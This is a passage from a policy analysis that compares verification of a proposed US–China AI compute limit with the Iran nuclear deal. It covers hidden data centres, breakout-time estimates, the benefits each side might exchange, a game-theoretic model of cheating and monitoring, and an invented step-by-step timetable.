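Inspectors could also look for the buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers that look out of place on a building its size. In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. They could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state took trouble to conceal it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed as another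 hiding place, though it is unclear whether anyone could build there at the scale frontier training needs.

How much this matters depends on the limit the parties choose. The next table shows a compute version of breakout time. It assumes an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. The two limits are the lowest and highest thresholds for banning training runs among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

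| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months |

A cluster near the edge of what satellites can detect could finish a forbidden training run in three days under the lower limit, but it would need eight years under the higher one, and somebody would probably notice or talk in that time. The higher limit is much easier to verify, but it also permits far more powerful models.

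Informants may be the best source on hidden sites. Whistleblower schemes need no new technology. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) points to a US financial regulator that pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Nobody knows how well such schemes would work against a loyal team in a closed state.

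As in Iran, a finding that a declaration is complete would be a poor condition for the first benefit, because inspectors might take years to reach it. But a hidden stock of chips would be usable from the first day, whereas Iran would have had to build and run a secret plant, so the parties could reasonably require more than Iran's partners did before releasing a benefit. They could require that sales records be opened and that inspectors carry out a few short-notice visits, and leave the finding on completeness for later.

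### Where chips differ from nuclear material

The most obvious objection is that there are too many chips to check and that private companies own them. The world has about a thousand times as many frontier AI chips as Iran had centrifuges. Inspectors could largely solve the problem of numbers by checking a sample, and IAEA inspectors already visit privately owned nuclear plants. Baker estimated in 2023 that inspections limited to data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. The industry is much larger now, so the estimate needs redoing. Companies would also worry about exposing their customers' data and their own models, but counting chips reveals much less than examining what they compute.

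A compute agreement would also need faster access than the JCPOA, within hours or a few days. The JCPOA's 24-day limit on access disputes was tolerable because uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find later. Computing leaves no such traces, and Baker notes that AI has no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^24 operations and be trucked away well before 24 days had passed.

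A trained model can also be copied. It consists of numbers called weights, and a model with a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Iran no longer had the uranium it shipped to Russia, but a developer could hand over or delete a model in front of inspectors and still keep a copy elsewhere. Limits on chips could still help, because running a powerful model for many users, or as many agents at once, takes a lot of chips. They would help less against a model that can do serious harm on a few machines. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop development before such models existed, because afterwards an agreement would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained.

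Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. After three years, a developer could match the result of a training run of 10^27 operations with about 4 × 10^25. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would then need about three and a half months instead of eight years.

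The parties could lower the limit on a schedule, but then they would have to find ever smaller clusters. They could also restrict research, as the 2025 draft proposes. This would be difficult to check, because about half the algorithmic advances behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, according to a study cited by Scher. Larger experiments are easier to detect, though, and researchers often need them to find out whether an idea works at scale. New methods let developers spread training across distant sites, and Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights this way. This is the most serious of the differences, because it would weaken an agreement even if everyone complied. A compute limit would give the parties time, as the JCPOA's limits did, and they would have to keep revising it.

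### Whether past training needs its own file

The parties to a compute agreement would have to decide how much each side must reveal about models it had already trained, a question similar to that of Iran's past weapons work. Past work matters more here in one respect, because the trained models still exist. If inspectors don't know which models a country had at the start, they can't easily tell whether a powerful system that appears later is old or was secretly trained after the agreement began. Scher lists tests for unexplained gains in ability among the possible verification methods, and these tests need a baseline.

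Disclosing past AI training should be easier than disclosing past nuclear work was for Iran, because most of that training broke no international rule and a company or government could describe it without admitting guilt. But companies would want to protect trade secrets, and armed forces would be reluctant to list their systems at all.

A full history would be very hard to verify. In the methods Ansari reviews for proving how a model was trained, the developer saves snapshots during training, and inspectors later rerun parts of it to see whether the results match. Developers who did not keep such records cannot create trustworthy ones afterwards, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, company files, electricity bills and whistleblowers.

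The parties could ask for something smaller before the first benefit. Each side could list its existing models above an agreed size, with the approximate computing used and the places where it keeps the weights, and promise to preserve its training records. Inspectors could confirm that they had the list and that the records were under seal, without having to certify that the list was complete. The parties should not declare the subject closed, since Iran was still citing the closure of its own file in 2026.

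## Choosing the benefits and timetable in an AI compute agreement

Iran gave up centrifuges and uranium and got access to money and oil buyers. A state that agreed to limit its AI chips would also want something in return, but most of what another AI power could offer would be computing power or models built with it. Some of the obvious benefits would therefore add to the danger the agreement was meant to limit.

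### What could play the part of sanctions relief

The closest counterpart to the sanctions on Iran is the US controls on AI chip exports to China, which date from 2022. In January 2026 the United States began to consider applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that by July the United States had licensed more Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible amid scrutiny in Washington and Beijing. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter to 25 October. In November its interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping them (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

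The US government therefore could not deliver this benefit alone, just as it could not make banks handle Iran's money. American policy was also unsteady. The head of the export-control bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in November the government tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi (Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026)).

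An exporter can stop future shipments but cannot recall chips it has delivered. $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 H100s at the 2025 price. Ansari points out that export controls assume somebody can verify how buyers use the chips after the sale, but do not make that possible. The checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose would take about a year to introduce, so chip exports would make a poor first benefit.

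Governments have tied access to conditions before. Since 2007 the United States has let approved buyers, at first in China, receive certain sensitive goods without a licence for each sale if they accept monitoring (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Chips could also carry locks that several governments must keep renewing, an option Scher and colleagues mention. The exporter could then withdraw the benefit after delivery. But Gomes cites a warning that even allies might avoid chips that another government could switch off. According to Harack and colleagues, when the United States considered sharing technology to secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons, Pakistan similarly feared that the technology might let Washington block their use.

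Access to cloud computing is easier to control because the chips stay with the host. The host can monitor the work and earn money from it, and the user gets computing power without building a data centre. The user's main worry is that the host will cut off access. Harack and colleagues treat this as a question of political commitment that verification cannot settle.

Access to AI models over the internet has the same weakness. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost the service and had no remedy under their contracts. It recommends that states negotiate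 guarantees of access. Handing over a copy of a model would solve the user's problem, but the sender could never take it back.

Sharing safety research is also irreversible, though much less dangerous. Harack and colleagues note that the United States offered the Soviet Union technology for keeping central control of nuclear weapons. The receiver can often repeat shared research to check that it is genuine, but may not know whether the sender held something back. Some safety research could also help a developer build stronger models, so the parties would have to agree on what to share.

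The last possible benefit is the other side's own restraint. A government that fears its rival's progress benefits when the rival stops, and no company or bank has to deliver this benefit.

| Benefit | Who controls it | Can the giver withdraw it? | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Both governments and the chip maker | Only future shipments, unless the chips have locks | Raises it |
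| Cloud computing | The host government and the cloud company | Yes, within days | Raises it somewhat, but the host can monitor use |
| Models over the internet | The developer and its government | Yes, within days | Depends on what the model can do |
| A copy of a model | The developer, until it hands the copy over | No | Could raise it a great deal |
| Safety research | Whoever did the research, until they share it | No | Usually lowers it |
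| Matching restraint | Each government | Yes, by restarting | Lowers it |

### One side first, or both together

The JCPOA put no limits on the nuclear programmes of Iran's partners. In an AI compute agreement, China and the United States would probably both accept limits, so each side's obligation would also be the other side's benefit. This favours simultaneous steps, because neither government would have to give up much before it saw the other do the same, and each would have the same remedy if the other stopped.

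Simultaneous steps have drawbacks too. Inspectors would have to start work in both countries at once, and a delay in one would hold up the other. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an equal step. Gomes cites 2025 figures from Epoch AI showing that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. If each switched off a fifth of its share, they would have 60% and 12% of today's total, and the ratio would stay the same. If each gave up the same amount, say five percentage points, they would have 70% and 10%, or seven to one. China would surely reject equal amounts, and it might also resent equal percentages because they would lock in the American lead.

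The case for one side going first is strongest when that side would lose little by it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival AI powers, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader could pause for two or three months to show good faith and still be ahead. But if the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

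It also makes sense for one side to act first when only the other can supply the benefit. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract other countries partly by offering them access to AI infrastructure. A country with few advanced chips could accept inspections before receiving cloud access, much as Iran completed verified nuclear steps before receiving sanctions relief. The United States and China would do better to carry out their own steps at the same time.

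### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

Even if both powers stop together, either could secretly resume. Gan calls the time available to respond the "response window". It is the time the cheating side needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any delay before the other side can restart its own work.

A follower advances through its own research and by borrowing ideas from the leader. Borrowing is quick while the gap is wide and slows as the gap closes. In a simple version with constant research speed, the relationship is:

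catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by borrowing, and u is the ratio of its borrowed progress to the progress from its own research when the leader stops. If δ is 13.2% and u is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag of six months.

In the full model, compute doubles every six months even during the pause. Research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so the window shrinks even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

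Gan then asks when a country gains by cheating. In the main example, which uses illustrative values, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody answers in time, and 1.0 if the two end up racing. If p is the chance that the other side finds out in time, a country that cheats can expect 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p). Compliance is at least as good once p reaches about 32%. With a shorter window, reaching 32% takes more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so it will accept monitoring costs only up to that amount.

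| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Below the 1.5 gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. Cooperation could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much. A one-month delay in restarting would bring the date forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8. The JCPOA allowed 24 days for disputes over access alone, which would use up most of that month.

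How well Iran's timetable fits this clock depends on where the count starts. The parties took six months to get from the final deal to Implementation Day, and six months into an AI pause the window would still be 10.25 months. But by Implementation Day, Iran had been under the interim freeze for two years. An AI pause that lasted that long before its main exchange would be past the point where either side would accept enough monitoring.

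Closely matched rivals would have even less time. If they are equal in capability, a cheat is ahead at once, so Gan asks how long a lead would have to be to decide the contest. If the answer is 12 months of full-speed progress, the window after d months of pause is:

window = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

That gives 12 months at the start and about 7 after a year, and cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If a lead of only six months is decisive, the agreement cannot start at the baseline cost of monitoring.

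In the model, the choice of benefit also affects the timetable. Chip exports would shorten the window by giving the follower more compute. Matched safety research, in which the follower commits to do as much safety research as the leader, would make cooperation safer and more valuable, and would move the date in the main example later, to month 25.5.

Gan acknowledges that the dates depend on assumptions nobody can yet measure. The 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of detecting one would need more than three times the monitoring that either side would pay for, even on the first day. The main example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the simulation the original leader still reaches the most advanced level first after the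 pause ends.

It is also uncertain whether anyone would carry out the threat to restart. The main example assumes milder risks than the scenario it is based on, in which racing from the start ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At 80%, the leader would at first prefer waiting to racing, so its threat would not be believable. Safety research during the pause would make the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement could then hold only until month 10.4.

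The parties' time is limited because compute keeps growing. An agreement could give them more time by putting new chips into monitored storage, provided that neither had a large hidden supply.

### The stages in the 2025 draft agreement

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their proposed ban on superintelligence. They call this path "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

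| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The US and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration and rule out being first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Both countries begin tracking chips and researching verification |
| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used |
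| 4 | The full agreement takes effect, with training limits and monitored chips |
| 5 | Governments use the time to work on safety and the social effects of superintelligence |
| 6 | The world builds superintelligence safely |

The order is sensible because the two governments test verification before they depend on it. The incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles part of stage 2. But the appendix gives no dates and does not specify what either country must prove before the next stage begins. Stage 4 contains nearly all the burdensome steps and does not put them in order, so the two governments would still have to negotiate the kind of exchange that the JCPOA set out in numbered paragraphs.

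The draft is more specific about what happens once the agreement is in force. A country accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The coalition can then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the country give up hardware. A review conference meets after three years, which is late by the standard of Gan's example, but a technical body could adjust the training limits sooner.

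Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This is much stricter than the JCPOA, which the United States left with a single decision. But a government that thought its supreme interests were at stake would probably not surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are difficult in practice and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. If the barriers fail, their draft relies on the threat of sabotage or military strikes.

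### An invented timetable

All quantities, prices and dates in the following example are invented. Country A has chips equivalent to 10 million H100s, and Country B has 2 million. A joint inspectorate, with staff from both countries and a director from a third, reports only on whether each listed step is complete.

| Day | Step | If a country misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both freeze their compute. New AI chips go from the factory into sealed storage, and inspectors watch the factories | The other may end the freeze on 48 hours' notice |
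| 30 | Both declare every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers | Inspections and later steps wait for up to 14 days, after which the other may end the freeze |
| 60 | Inspectors finish checking 600 chips in each country | They check another 600 within 14 days, and a second failure ends the freeze |
| 75 | Both switch off and seal 10% of their chips: 1 million in A, 200,000 in B | The other may restart chips until the two percentages match |
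| 105 | Both switch off and seal another 10% | The same |
| 120 | The inspectorate reports whether all the steps are complete | No benefit until they are |
| 125 | B gets a year's cloud access to 100,000 of A's running chips, in a third country | A pays compensation |
| 155 | Auditors report how much computing time B received | A pays for the shortfall, and B may later restart chips |
| 180 | The freeze ends unless both renew it | Both may restart everything |

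Each country's main benefit is the other's restraint. B also gets cloud access because equal percentages alone would preserve A's lead. The host wires the cloud chips in groups of 1,000 without fast links between groups, so that B can run existing models for many users but would struggle to train a very large one.

Inspectors pick the 600 chips at random, and a country fails if three or more are missing without a replacement record. If 1% of its declared chips were missing, the country would fail about 94% of the time. An honest country with errors in 0.1% of its records would fail about 2% of the time, so a failure leads to a second sample before any harsher response.

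The parties can renew the freeze twice, for 180 days each time, so it lasts at most 540 days. That is nearly 18 months, just short of the limit in Gan's main example. Parties that are nearly equal might allow only one renewal.

Suppose that in the second round B has sealed only 120,000 of the 200,000 chips due by day 105. Within five days, it says that hospitals and banks need the other 80,000. The inspectorate does not judge the excuse and reports on day 120 that the step is incomplete, so cloud access does not begin. B has switched off 16% of its chips and A has switched off 20%, so A may restart 400,000 to match B's percentage. Keeping those chips idle for the 15 days B was in default cost A $288 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is a lot of money but does not threaten its lead. If B seals the missing chips by day 150, A seals its 400,000 again and cloud access starts five days later.

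Now suppose B does everything on time and A doesn't. Cloud access starts on day 125, but the company running the data centre worries about its government's export rules and turns away most of B's work. A had promised 72 million chip-hours over the 30 days. The auditors, who read the logs and also send ordinary jobs, find that B got 28.8 million, or 40%. Before the freeze, A had placed $432 million with a neutral bank, enough to cover three months without any service. The bank pays B $2 for each missing chip-hour, or $86.4 million in total.

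Money is a poor substitute if B wanted computing power. If the second month is no better, the agreement therefore lets B restart 60,000 of its own sealed chips, the number that the cloud service failed to provide. Iran had no such remedy when the banks turned its business away. If A left the agreement, B could restart all 400,000 chips within days, since it had destroyed nothing. But B could not take back the list of its data centres, which A's intelligence services would keep.
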